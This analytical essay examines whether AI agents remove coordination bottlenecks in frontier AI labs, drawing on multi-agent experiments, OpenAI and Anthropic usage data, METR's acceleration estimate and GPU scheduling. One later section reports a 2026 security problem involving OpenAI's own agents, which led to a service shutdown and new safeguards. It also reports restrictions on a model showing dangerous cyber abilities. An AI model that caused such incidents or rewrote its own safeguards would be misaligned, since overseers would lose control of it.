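Wu and colleagues varied team size more widely, from one agent to 32, on eight web development tasks. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, which they interpret as the point where coordination begins to outweigh the benefits of working in parallel. But a lab pays for all the tokens, and the total rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent was the cheapest way to finish the application. Larger teams might still have been faster or better, but this part of the study didn't measure speed or quality.

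### A team that does AI research

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) is the closest of these experiments to a lab's own work. Its usual team has three analyst agents and six experimenters, with no central planner. The agents work through a shared record that contains the best program so far, the result of every experiment, a list of dead ends and a forum. Analysts read the record and propose experiments, and other agents criticize the proposals before an experimenter runs them. An experimenter takes a proposal from a queue, applies the change to the best program, trains it and records the result. If a gain is small enough to be luck, the experimenter repeats the run with a different random seed. When a team stops making progress, the agents reopen the discussion and may regroup.

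On one task, improving the training of a small language model, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a result that a single-agent system, Autoresearch, reached in 65. When both started from a program the team had already improved, the team found seven more improvements, while Autoresearch found none in 100 experiments. The team's advantage was less clear on 24 biomedical tasks. Its average result beat 74% of human entries on the public leaderboards, and Autoresearch's beat 66%. Each average had a standard error of six or seven points.

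This is good evidence that agents can coordinate research through a written record, without meetings, managers or any exchange of internal states. It is also a modest version of Patel's central model, since every agent can use what any agent has learned. But the comparison counts only experiments, not the computing the nine agents use to read and debate. The result still favours the team if experiments account for most of the cost, as they usually do in a frontier lab.

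None of these studies gave the same tasks to a team of people, so they don't directly show whether agents coordinate more cheaply. But agents seem almost certain to be cheaper in absolute terms. Destefanis and Aste put the list price of everything eight agents wrote in a run of the message-heavy task at about $4.30. That excludes the text the agents reread, but even a short meeting of eight programmers would cost much more.

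Whether coordination is a bottleneck depends on how much effort it takes relative to the rest of the work. If agents reduce the effort of both research and coordination tenfold, coordination's share of the total stays the same. Patel's argument requires the effort of coordination to fall faster than that of research, and the experiments give mixed evidence on that. Shared records and broadcasts limit the number of messages, but reading, monitoring and interface mismatches can all increase as the team grows.

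### What a team of nearly 2,000 agents achieved

A far larger team of agents worked on the biology project that OpenAI announced on 21 October 2026 in *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*. Its partners were the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research. Scientists had disrupted 1,947 disease-linked genes in mice and measured the effects in about 7.7 million brain cells, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026), and the agents interpreted the results. They analysed cell responses and searched the literature separately, then combined their findings into one atlas, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (凤凰网, 2026).

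The 1,946 agents finished in 32 minutes, or about 43 days of combined running time. The researchers estimated that a person would need several months to a year, but did not time anyone. In a blind comparison described in EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), experts preferred the large team's interpretation in 45 of 60 judgments and a single agent's in 10, with five ties. In the largest workload, the team cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11. The experts judged the reports but did not test the biology, so the explanations could still be wrong.

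The brain data suited a large team because its parts hardly depended on each other. An agent can interpret one disrupted gene without waiting for results on another, and a mistake about one gene leaves most of the atlas intact. The work resembles Simon's nearly decomposable systems and Brooks's example of picking cotton, which he thought people could divide among themselves without communicating.

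A search for a mathematical proof would suit a large team for another reason. Every step of a proof has to be right, but mathematicians need only one proof, so most attempts can fail without harm. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a one in 5,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 86%. A computer can also check a finished proof, so nobody has to read through the failed attempts to find one that works.

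### Whether AI research is like these tasks

In parts of AI research, thousands of agents could read training logs, search the literature or look for errors in a dataset with little need to consult each other. Searching for new ideas is like searching for a proof in that a lab can tolerate many failures, although it has to train a model to test each idea.

The main model is another matter, because there the lab needs many things to work at once.

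| Effort | What agents can do separately | What has to fit together | How to find out whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Try different approaches | The steps of one proof | A computer checks the proof |
| Brain data | Interpret different genes | Very little | Laboratory experiments |
| Small language model | Test different changes | Changes to one short-lived program | Train the model again |
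| A lab's main model | Run small trials of different improvements | Every improvement in the core training run | Large trials, then the run itself |

Suppose a core training run combines 20 improvements, and each has a 95% chance of working alongside the others. If those chances are independent, there is only about a 36% chance that all 20 will work. Adding agents to a search almost automatically raises the chance of success, but here extra agents help only if they make the individual improvements more reliable or find conflicts in advance.

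Gao and colleagues' team searched for improvements and combined them at the same time, because each experiment changed the best program so far and a change counted as an improvement only if it helped that program. A lab can, and probably should, work the same way with small models. But it cannot afford to retrain its largest models after every change, and improvements that work together in a small model may not work together in a large one.

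Patel's premises help only partly here. Agents that shared every internal state would avoid conflicts like those that defeated the eight-agent teams, in which the answer was split among the agents. But the lab would still have to run a trial to find out whether a new filter and a new training schedule cancel out at full scale, because none of the copies would have that information to share.

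## Whether labs would rebuild themselves around agents

Patel describes a company already built around AI, but the labs of 2026 began as companies of people. Several of the advantages Patel lists, such as copying a whole team or letting one model absorb everyone's work, are worth little to a lab that keeps its human teams and gives each member some agents. So the view that coordination will stop being a bottleneck depends on labs redesigning themselves.

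People who expect labs to rebuild themselves around agents usually give an economic reason. Agents are cheap for the work they do, a lab organized around them would progress faster than one that isn't, and rivals would have to copy it or fall behind.

### Why a lab might redesign

Adding agents to a lab organized around people can waste most of the agents' speed. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a daily meeting has to approve each step before the next begins. The project takes ten days whether each step takes a person seven hours or an agent twenty minutes. Without the meetings, the agent would finish in under four hours, so the lab gains far more by changing its approvals than by buying faster agents.

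Agents' uneven ability gives labs another reason to reorganize. *On Jaggedness*, an essay on AI's mix of strengths and weaknesses, uses the O-ring model from economics, in which a job succeeds only if every task in it succeeds. The job's chance of success is therefore the product of the chances for each task. In a job of ten tasks, a person who succeeds at each task 95% of the time completes the job 60% of the time. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time at nine of the tasks and 25% of the time at the tenth completes the job only 23% of the time, so a sensible manager keeps the person. But if the lab gives the tenth task to a specialist as a separate job, the agent completes the other nine 91% of the time and the person 63%, which makes the agent the better choice even though its abilities haven't changed.

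In November 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A lab with agents like these has good reason to separate the two kinds of work, even if one person has always done both.

According to the essay, this incentive will last until AI's worst performance is better than a human's. This weakens the argument that redesign is inevitable, because an agent that was good at everything could take over a researcher's existing job, meetings included, without the lab changing its structure. Uneven ability is therefore a reason to redesign only during a transition, which may be short. After that, the case for redesign depends on things people can't do however skilled they are, like making a thousand copies of themselves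 or working through every night.

Competition also may not push every lab to reorganize. A lab that falls behind has to change, but a lab in a close race may not want to spend three months reorganizing while its rivals train models. Reorganizing does reduce output. In July 2026, new security restrictions made OpenAI's teams rework their procedures, and some kinds of training fell sharply in the meantime. And agents improve so quickly that a lab might finish fitting its structure to one model's weaknesses just as the next model removes them.

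Some AI safety researchers who want their field to prepare for "fleets" of research agents compare the redesign they favor to the industrial revolution. Industrialization broke the craftsman's job into repeatable steps on an assembly line instead of producing mechanical craftsmen. They think research institutions lag behind what AI can already do because nobody has organized the work around AI's limitations. But they recommend changing existing workflows step by step, since they see too much theorizing about the ideal automated lab as a risk in itself. If most labs follow that advice, it may be hard to tell when one has become a different kind of organization.

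### What happened when factories electrified

The economic historian Paul David described the best-known precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which tried to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. Owners had to place machines according to how much power each one needed, and they built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short. When a shaft stopped, so did every machine attached to it.

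Many factory owners who switched to electricity put in large motors and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some power but left the factories much as they were. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and repair or rearrange one department while the others kept running.

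After the first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, electric motors took about forty years to reach half of the mechanical power in American factories. In 1899 they still supplied less than 5%. Manufacturing productivity then grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

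The case is decent evidence that labs would move toward rebuilding. Factory owners had strong reasons to keep what they had, but they rebuilt once they saw what a rebuilt factory could do. It is still only one case, and people cite it because it fits, leaving out the technologies that worked well in the old buildings.

The history of factory electrification is weaker evidence about delay, because the causes David identified don't all apply equally to labs. Old factories were durable and still made money, so tearing them down often didn't pay. The equivalent in a lab is its training code, evaluations and internal tools, which take a lot of work to replace, but agents can help rewrite them. Electricity was expensive until utilities grew and its relative price fell, whereas labs already run agents on a large scale. Architects and engineers had to learn to design the new factories, and labs probably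 face the same problem, since hardly anyone has run a research organization made of agents. These comparisons suggest a delay of years rather than decades, though the history doesn't support a more precise estimate.

David also noted that industries with fast-growing demand tended to be the first to electrify properly, because they were putting up new buildings anyway. By analogy, AI-native research might appear first in a new company, or in a new division that an existing lab sets up alongside its human teams.

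People who compare labs to electrified factories tend to leave out the effect on coordination. With separate motors, machines no longer had to start and stop with a common shaft. But owners used this freedom to arrange machines in sequence, and on a moving assembly line a delay at one station holds up every station after it. The rebuilt factory needed less coordination over power and more over the flow of work, though much of that coordination was built into the layout, so no foreman had to think about it. A lab rebuilt around agents might likewise have fewer meetings and a stricter order in which agents pass work to each other.

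### How far OpenAI had moved

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has spoken of eventually having a whole research lab inside a data centre. The company's official goals are more modest. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI said it had reached its target of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, also working under human supervision, by March 2028.

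The report shows that the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, that had risen to daily use worth more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million, which may well be more than many of them earn. Udinmwen puts the highest bills in November at $23,000 a day. Agents may be cheap for what they do, but a lab that spends this much on them has good reason to change procedures that waste their time.

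Agents' total running time overtook human working time only in June, and by mid-August it had reached the 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday mentioned earlier. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the hours that agents run, including subagents started by other agents, and dividing by eight. So 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours, about what a single agent would accumulate by running day and night. Agents didn't necessarily do three times as much research as people, because six hours without progress add as much to the total as six hours spent on a breakthrough.

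More researchers were also running four or more agents at once. This changes a researcher's work, since someone with four agents is in some ways the manager of a small team. But a researcher's attention limits how many agents they can run. If each agent needs ten minutes of attention every hour, six agents take up all of the researcher's time. Making the agents twice as fast doesn't help if they then need help twice as often. A lab can get past this limit only if agents need less help with each task or get it from other agents.

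In 2026, agents still needed a good deal of human help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. If those were disproportionately open-ended, the published rates overstate how often agents succeeded.

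Udinmwen reports that by November the agents could finish, without human help, 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) specifies that researchers had delegated these tasks. Researchers presumably delegate what they expect agents to manage, so the rate for all tasks of that length would probably be lower. But people who trust their agents more will delegate harder work, which can hold the success rate down even as the agents improve.

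A 46% success rate is very useful to a person who can deal with the failures, but much less useful in a lab where agents hand their work to each other. If three tasks in a row each have an independent 46% chance of success, all three succeed about 10% of the time. Retries would improve on that, provided something in the lab detects the failures. At a 90% success rate per task, all three would succeed about 73% of the time. For a long while, a lab could therefore see little benefit from removing people from the middle of its process, then see a large benefit after a fairly modest improvement in the agents.

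Alongside writing code, agents gave noticeably more help with technical problems and monitoring training runs during 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output. The number of experiments per researcher also rose, reaching a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot too. None of this required a new structure, since a human lab that hired thousands of capable assistants would show the same changes.

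Roles show some signs of changing. In a separate account of how its agents affect work, OpenAI describes non-technical staff using them for coding, data work and debugging outside their job descriptions. The number of non-developers on its staff who use its coding agent rose twelvefold from August 2025. Someone who can fix a data script alone no longer has to wait for an engineer. That removes a dependency between two people, which affects coordination more directly than anything the running-time figures measure, and it happened without a reorganization.

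### What the measurements at Anthropic add

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, had changed more by mid-2026. In the second quarter of that year, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024.

More code doesn't mean proportionally more research. Kwa (2026) used several standard economic models to estimate how much coding agents alone had raised a researcher's total output, and every estimate was more than double. The estimates assume that a line of code in 2026 is as good and as concise as one from before 2025, but agents can easily write long-winded code. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic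 thought in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) bears more directly on how labs are structured. It estimates that Claude, the company's AI model, led 26% of its AI research work in August 2026. The figure depends heavily on what counts as leading rather than helping. If a person decided that data filters were worth studying and an agent then planned and ran the entire study, two careful observers might disagree about who led. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. That assumes the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the work Claude already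 leads, but labs are likely to hand over the easiest work first.

All of these figures describe activity inside the lab. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure the results of that activity. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and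 October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of method. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

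The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish than its rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from rival developers. METR acknowledges that much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

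Even so, this is the most relevant measurement so far for the coordination question. The benchmarks here measure the lab's product, and Anthropic can only improve that product by bringing together ideas, code, chips and separate improvements in one model. This makes the scores relevant even though the benchmark tasks, like METR's own, mostly leave out coordination. If coordination had been holding Anthropic to its old pace, faster coding and experiments would have produced longer queues before each core training run, and the scores would have risen no faster than before.

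Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the effect on researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. A model's capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Cotra's own range for the speedup in methods is 2 to 3 times, which allows for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused.
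2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally in a standard economic model (the Cobb-Douglas model), progress on methods rises with the square root of labour. A speedup of 2 to 3 times then needs 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra settles on roughly 10 times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

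The argument depends heavily on its second step. If labour's exponent in the model were 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 2.5-fold speedup in methods would need 3.7 times the labour instead of 6.3. The staff reports are weak evidence because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

Cotra stresses that the tenfold figure means each researcher works as if ten days passed for every day outside. That is a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. If so, the most likely reason agents could do what hiring could not is that they added effort without adding people for each researcher to keep informed.

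### More labour or a new organization

The Decoder describes a scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more while people keep control of the direction. Anthropic sees itself on this path. Such a company would avoid much human coordination by being small, but its 100 people would still be a human organization in charge of a very large amount of machine labour.

OpenAI in late 2026 looked like an early version of that. Researchers chose the projects, started most of the work and stepped in when it went wrong. eWeek described a growing layer of machine labour around each researcher, which fits the data better than "AI-native" does. Anthropic is harder to judge, because an estimate that Claude led a quarter of the research fits either description.

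If neither lab had really rebuilt itself, METR's result doesn't fit a simple reading of the electrification story. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rebuilt, while Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace with its human structure mostly in place. Optimists can take this as a sign that a redesign would bring much more. But it also gives labs less reason to redesign, since a lab already going twice as fast may not want to disturb what works. Those who expect coordination to remain a bottleneck can add that a human structure that copes with twice the pace might fail at ten times. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year, which counts against an early failure. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers of the public version can't tell how closely METR looked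 at coordination.

Running time, lines of code and benchmark scores would rise in either kind of lab, so they can't show which kind a lab has become, but other observations could.

| Observation | Human lab with more labour | AI-native lab |
|---|---|---|
| Where agents get their tasks | Mostly from researchers | Mostly from other agents |
| Weekends and holidays | Agents finish what people left them | Agents keep starting new lines of work |
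| Two teams' changes conflict | The researchers involved sort it out | The agents involved sort it out |
| Records of experiments | Memos and slides, with agents reading them too | Files for agents, with summaries for people |
| A better model arrives | Each researcher gets more done | The lab also regroups its projects |

The source of agents' tasks should be the easiest of these to measure. OpenAI's totals already include both the agents that researchers start and the subagents those agents start, so the company could publish the two separately. A rising share of subagents would suggest that the lab is reorganizing around agents but wouldn't prove it, because one agent can split a researcher's request into fifty pieces without deciding anything important. Stronger evidence would be an agent on one team regularly asking an agent on another team for a change to shared code and getting it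 without either researcher being involved.

Data on how researchers spend their time would also help, and OpenAI's November report includes a section on this. The relevant measure for coordination is how they divide their hours outside coding. If researchers write less code and spend the time steering agents, the lab has more labour. If they also spend much less time keeping each other informed, while the number of interdependent projects stays the same or grows, something else has taken over that coordination.

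A lab could also test this directly by giving two groups the same chips and models and similar research goals, then letting one keep its usual structure while the other designs its procedures for agents from the start. It would be better to count the improvements from each group that make it into the core training run than to count experiments, because a group that runs thousands of experiments nobody else can use has only moved the coordination problem to the next team. The lab would have to assign people at random, since the keenest users of agents would probably volunteer for the new group. With only two groups the result would be noisy, but it would still be better evidence about redesign than another year of figures on how long the agents ran.

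## Why shared infrastructure forces coordination

A lab whose agents did all the work would still have a limited number of chips, one core training run and a few services that all its projects used. People who expect coordination to persist draw three arguments from this. A lab can't run every experiment, so someone or something must choose between them. Improvements found by different teams have to work together in one model. And a fault or security restriction in a shared system can stop everyone who uses it. The arguments are independent. A lab with plenty of chips, for example, would still have to combine its improvements and keep its shared systems running.

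Agents have already removed some of the coordination that shared infrastructure causes. OpenAI found that the number of new posts per day had fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. As far as the company knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. Together with the shrinking office hours, this is good evidence that agents now answer many questions that used to interrupt a colleague, but weaker evidence that less goes wrong. If fifty agents each work around the same bug in a data loader, the team that maintains the loader may never hear about it, unless the lab has the agents report what they fixed.

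Troubleshooting was easy to hand over to an agent because the researcher needed only knowledge, which the agent can supply without taking it from anyone else. But two experiments cannot use the same chip at the same time.

### Choosing between experiments

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is much smaller than a frontier lab, but it has described in unusual detail how its researchers share GPUs, the processors that train AI models. According to Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, about 150 researchers use thousands of GPUs, and at any moment they want two to three times as many as there are.

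Ai2's old scheduler ran jobs in order of priority and let teams protect some jobs from interruption. Eventually every job that ran had high priority, so priority no longer helped decide which jobs to run first. Researchers who could not get GPUs quickly enough for debugging kept empty jobs running to reserve them. Engineers handling a maintenance request spent most of their time on it negotiating with whoever was using the machine.

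Agents that shared the lab's goals could do some of this too, even though much of it looks specific to humans because people were protecting their own projects. An agent that knows nothing about the other 300 experiments can't tell that its own is less urgent. Holding on to a GPU can also look sensible if getting it back takes two hours.

Ai2 replaced priorities with budgets. Managers decide in advance what share of GPU time each project gets, and the scheduler applies those shares as jobs arrive. It may interrupt a job only after a guaranteed minimum running time. *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of the results, reports that teams received 98% of their promised GPU time in a 30-day trial. Before the change, the slowest tenth of debugging jobs waited at least two hours, and afterwards that threshold fell to 30 seconds. Repairs that needed a person fell by 74%, because jobs now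 left faulty machines automatically. In return, researchers had to accept an eight-hour limit on protected interactive sessions. Ai2 was still looking into long waits for large jobs, which need many GPUs together when the free ones are often scattered in small groups.

The cluster was 98% occupied before and after Ai2 introduced the budgets, so they produced almost no extra computing. They changed who waited and saved people a lot of arguing. Ai2 used long-established scheduling methods and human managers, so a lab doesn't need to be AI-native to get most of the benefit. An AI-native lab could go further and have an agent revise the budgets every hour. But Ai2 points out that nobody can forecast demand precisely without knowing how new experiments will turn out. The agent would still have to judge which lines of research deserved computing time, and it could be wrong.

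Internal prices are another way to make that judgment. A lab could give each project credits and let the price of a GPU-hour rise when the queue is long. A project with an urgent bug would pay the high price, and one that could wait would buy cheaper hours at night. No central planner would need to know what every project was doing, but someone would still have to decide how many credits each project got, which would raise much the same argument as before. Prices also undervalue work that mainly helps other teams, such as fixing an error in a shared evaluation. Agents that cared about the whole lab could bid more for such work, but they would have to find out what it was worth to everyone else, which prices were supposed to make unnecessary.

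Automatic allocation works best when the lab can measure what it wants. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) describes how Runway, which makes AI video models, divides GPUs among the models that serve its customers. A program gives the next GPU to the queue whose longest waits would shrink most, recalculates, and repeats. Nobody has to debate these allocations because waiting times are easy to measure, unlike the value of a data filter that no one has tried.

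Allocating computing is also riskier when the workers are people who can leave. Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) report in the Wall Street Journal article *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards. The timing suggests that he left because of the cut but doesn't prove it. An AI agent would not have resigned, but Google would still have had too few chips for both projects.

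Faster workers make the choice harder. Suppose a lab can run 100 experiments a week and its researchers propose 250. If agents raise the number of proposals to 2,500, the lab goes from accepting 40% of them to accepting 4%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the same kind of model as Cotra, with slightly more weight on labour:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45

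In the equation Tadepalli uses, ten times the labour with the same computing gives about 3.5 times the progress, while ten times both gives ten times the progress. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to add computing as AI sped up its researchers. After allowing for the added computing, AI's own share of the acceleration METR measured falls from 80% to less than half. The equation's exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this equation.

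Labs might ease the shortage for a while by buying more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. Once they have most of it, their growth will depend more on how fast the world makes chips. In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI startups may have rented too many servers, so not every developer is short. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* that there would not be enough computing in the world to meet demand, though he has an interest in saying so because OpenAI spends heavily on computing. The argument from scarcity still applies to any lab with more worthwhile experiments than it can run,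 and agents are very good at producing experiments.

### Ten improvements and 45 pairs

Suppose ten teams each find an improvement, and each one makes the lab's model better when tested alone. The lab wants all ten in its next core training run. Any two of them might interfere with each other, and there are

10 × 9 / 2 = 45

pairs. This is Brooks's formula again, but it now counts pairs of improvements instead of pairs of workers, so it doesn't matter how many workers there are or how fast they communicate. A single agent that had found all ten improvements would face the same 45 pairs.

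Even if any two improvements rarely interfere, a clash becomes likely when many are combined. Ten improvements form 45 pairs, and if each pair has an independent 2% chance of clashing, the chance of at least one clash is about 60%. With 20 improvements there are 190 pairs, and the chance rises to 98%. If a lab's agents find improvements twice as fast but the lab keeps the same schedule of core training runs, each run therefore has about four times as many possible clashes.

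The lab could test every pair of improvements in advance. If each trial used 1% of the core training run's compute, 45 trials would use 45% of it. Trials a tenth of that size would bring the total down to 4.5%, but they would use smaller models, whose results are less reliable for predicting how the large one will behave. Training runs also differ by chance, so at a false alarm rate of 5%, about two of the 45 pairs would seem to clash when they didn't. Some clashes may also need three improvements at once, which would add 120 combinations to test.

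Another approach is to train a model with all ten improvements and investigate only if the result is disappointing. The usual way to find a fault, testing each half of the changes separately, fails if improvements 3 and 8 clash, because the first five and the last five will both look fine. Adding the improvements one at a time avoids this problem, because each trial starts from the best combination so far, as in Gao and colleagues' team of agents. But the ten trials then have to run in sequence, so if each takes a week, the lab waits ten weeks, however many agents it has.

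None of these methods is fully reliable unless small models behave like large ones. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace large ones, and some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale. Small tests can therefore lead a lab to drop an improvement that would have helped its main model. They can also miss a conflict between two changes. For example, a filter that removes half the training data may not harm a small model, which needs little data. But the full-size model may run out of fresh text and have to repeat some, and a training schedule designed for fresh text may then work badly.

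An AI-native lab could automate much of the testing. Every night, agents could merge the latest improvements into a common small model, train it and flag anything that got worse. They could also read the code for all ten improvements and predict which pairs were likely to clash, such as two that change how fast the model learns. If this narrowed 45 pairs to nine, the larger trials would use 9% of a core run's computing instead of 45%. Patel's idea of agents that share everything they know would help, because one agent could understand all ten improvements in detail, which few people could.

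The nightly tests would take chips from other experiments, though, and the agents would miss clashes that nobody could predict from the code. The common model would also keep changing, so an improvement that passed on Monday might fail on Thursday because of another team's change. Someone would then have to decide which of the two to alter. The lab could prevent many clashes by confining each improvement to its own part of the system, but it would then give up improvements that affect several parts.

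This is a strong argument about delay but a weaker one about coordination, because a lone worker would need the same trials and wait the same ten weeks. Having ten teams adds only the work of writing compatible code, finishing by the same date and agreeing on which of two clashing improvements to drop. Agents could probably greatly reduce that work, but the lab would still have to wait for its trials.

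### When a common system stops

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered a security problem involving its own agents and temporarily shut down a service that many training runs relied on. The service supplied containers, which are closed-off environments where a model can run code during training. OpenAI restored it with restrictions that made teams rework their procedures. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

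Ordinary research lost more than the sharp fall in reinforcement learning suggests. Until 6 August, reinforcement learning experiments on OpenAI's new Astra models still received some GPU time, but most of it went to testing the safety and security improvements themselves.

On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have dangerous cyber abilities led OpenAI to restrict it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had about a quarter of the GPUs in this kind of work before the restriction, and that the total number of GPUs in that work fell by about 2%.

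Each side of the debate can cite these events. In July, a fault in a shared service delayed unrelated projects, and there is no reason to think that a lab without people would have avoided the delay. Agents were part of the problem. In August, the GPUs stayed almost fully in use despite a restriction on one class of models, because researchers found other work to run. This is evidence against the idea that any lab-wide rule stops research. But GPU use is a poor measure of progress, because if the Astra experiments had been the best use of those GPUs, researchers replaced them with less valuable work.

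Agents could have shortened some of the disruption by rewriting the affected procedures or finding new uses for idle GPUs within minutes. They could have done less to shorten the pause itself, because its length depended on when OpenAI was satisfied with its new safeguards. A lab that has just had a security problem with its agents may be reluctant to let them rewrite those safeguards. Such pauses may become more common. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects and hopes that labs will often slow down voluntarily until they have shared safety standards.

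A lab can contain faults by splitting its machines into separate clusters, so that a failure in one leaves the others running. Runway keeps the GPUs that serve customers apart from those it uses for research, so a research job that goes wrong can't interrupt service to customers, and engineers can try risky upgrades on the research side first. But moving a machine from one side to the other takes 20 to 60 minutes, whereas in a single cluster it would be a scheduling decision.

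Partitions also need more spare capacity. Waiting times rise steeply as processors approach full use, and by Dorsey and Kafonek's approximation they are five times as long at 98% as at 90%. A large pool can safely run closer to full use than a small one, because random surges in demand partly cancel out. Dorsey and Kafonek give a rule of thumb:

processors needed ≈ average load + β√(average load)

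The load is the average number of processors that would be busy, and β is a safety factor. If β is 1, a pool of 400 processors can handle an average load of about 380. Ten separate pools of 40 can handle only about 340 in total, so partitioning loses the equivalent of 40 processors. The loss would probably be smaller for research, since an experiment can wait longer than a customer.

Lending idle GPUs recovers some of the loss. Runway's *No Idle GPUs* reports that GPU use rose by more than 20 percentage points when teams kept reserved shares but could borrow whatever others left idle. When the owners want their GPUs back, the borrowers' jobs stop and return to the queue. Lending also makes the partitions depend on each other again, through the program that manages the loans. Dorsey and Kafonek found that one controller with information about every cluster did better than many controllers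 with partial information, so sharing worked best when it added another system that all the clusters depended on. They had the controller follow a few fixed schedules that people could review, and judged that this avoided many of the ways a fully autonomous controller could fail.

Even if a lab keeps its clusters separate, one flaw can affect all of them if they use the same training code or agents based on the same model. OpenAI's August restriction applied to the Astra model itself, so spreading Astra's experiments over ten clusters would not have avoided it.

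### Where the need to coordinate would go

Automated scheduling, internal prices and integration tests reduce the work of coordination without eliminating it. Programs handle most of the routine decisions, but projects still compete for the same chips and end up in the same model. The need to coordinate disappears only where one project stops depending on another, as when an agent fixes an experiment that used to need another team's help, or when two projects have separate clusters and never exchange machines, code or results.

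A lab could in principle divide itself into ten small labs, each with its own model and no need to talk to the others. But each model would get only a tenth of the computing power and, unless the small labs shared their discoveries, only its own lab's improvements. Frontier labs accept the trouble of sharing because they want one very capable model, and using AI agents doesn't change that.

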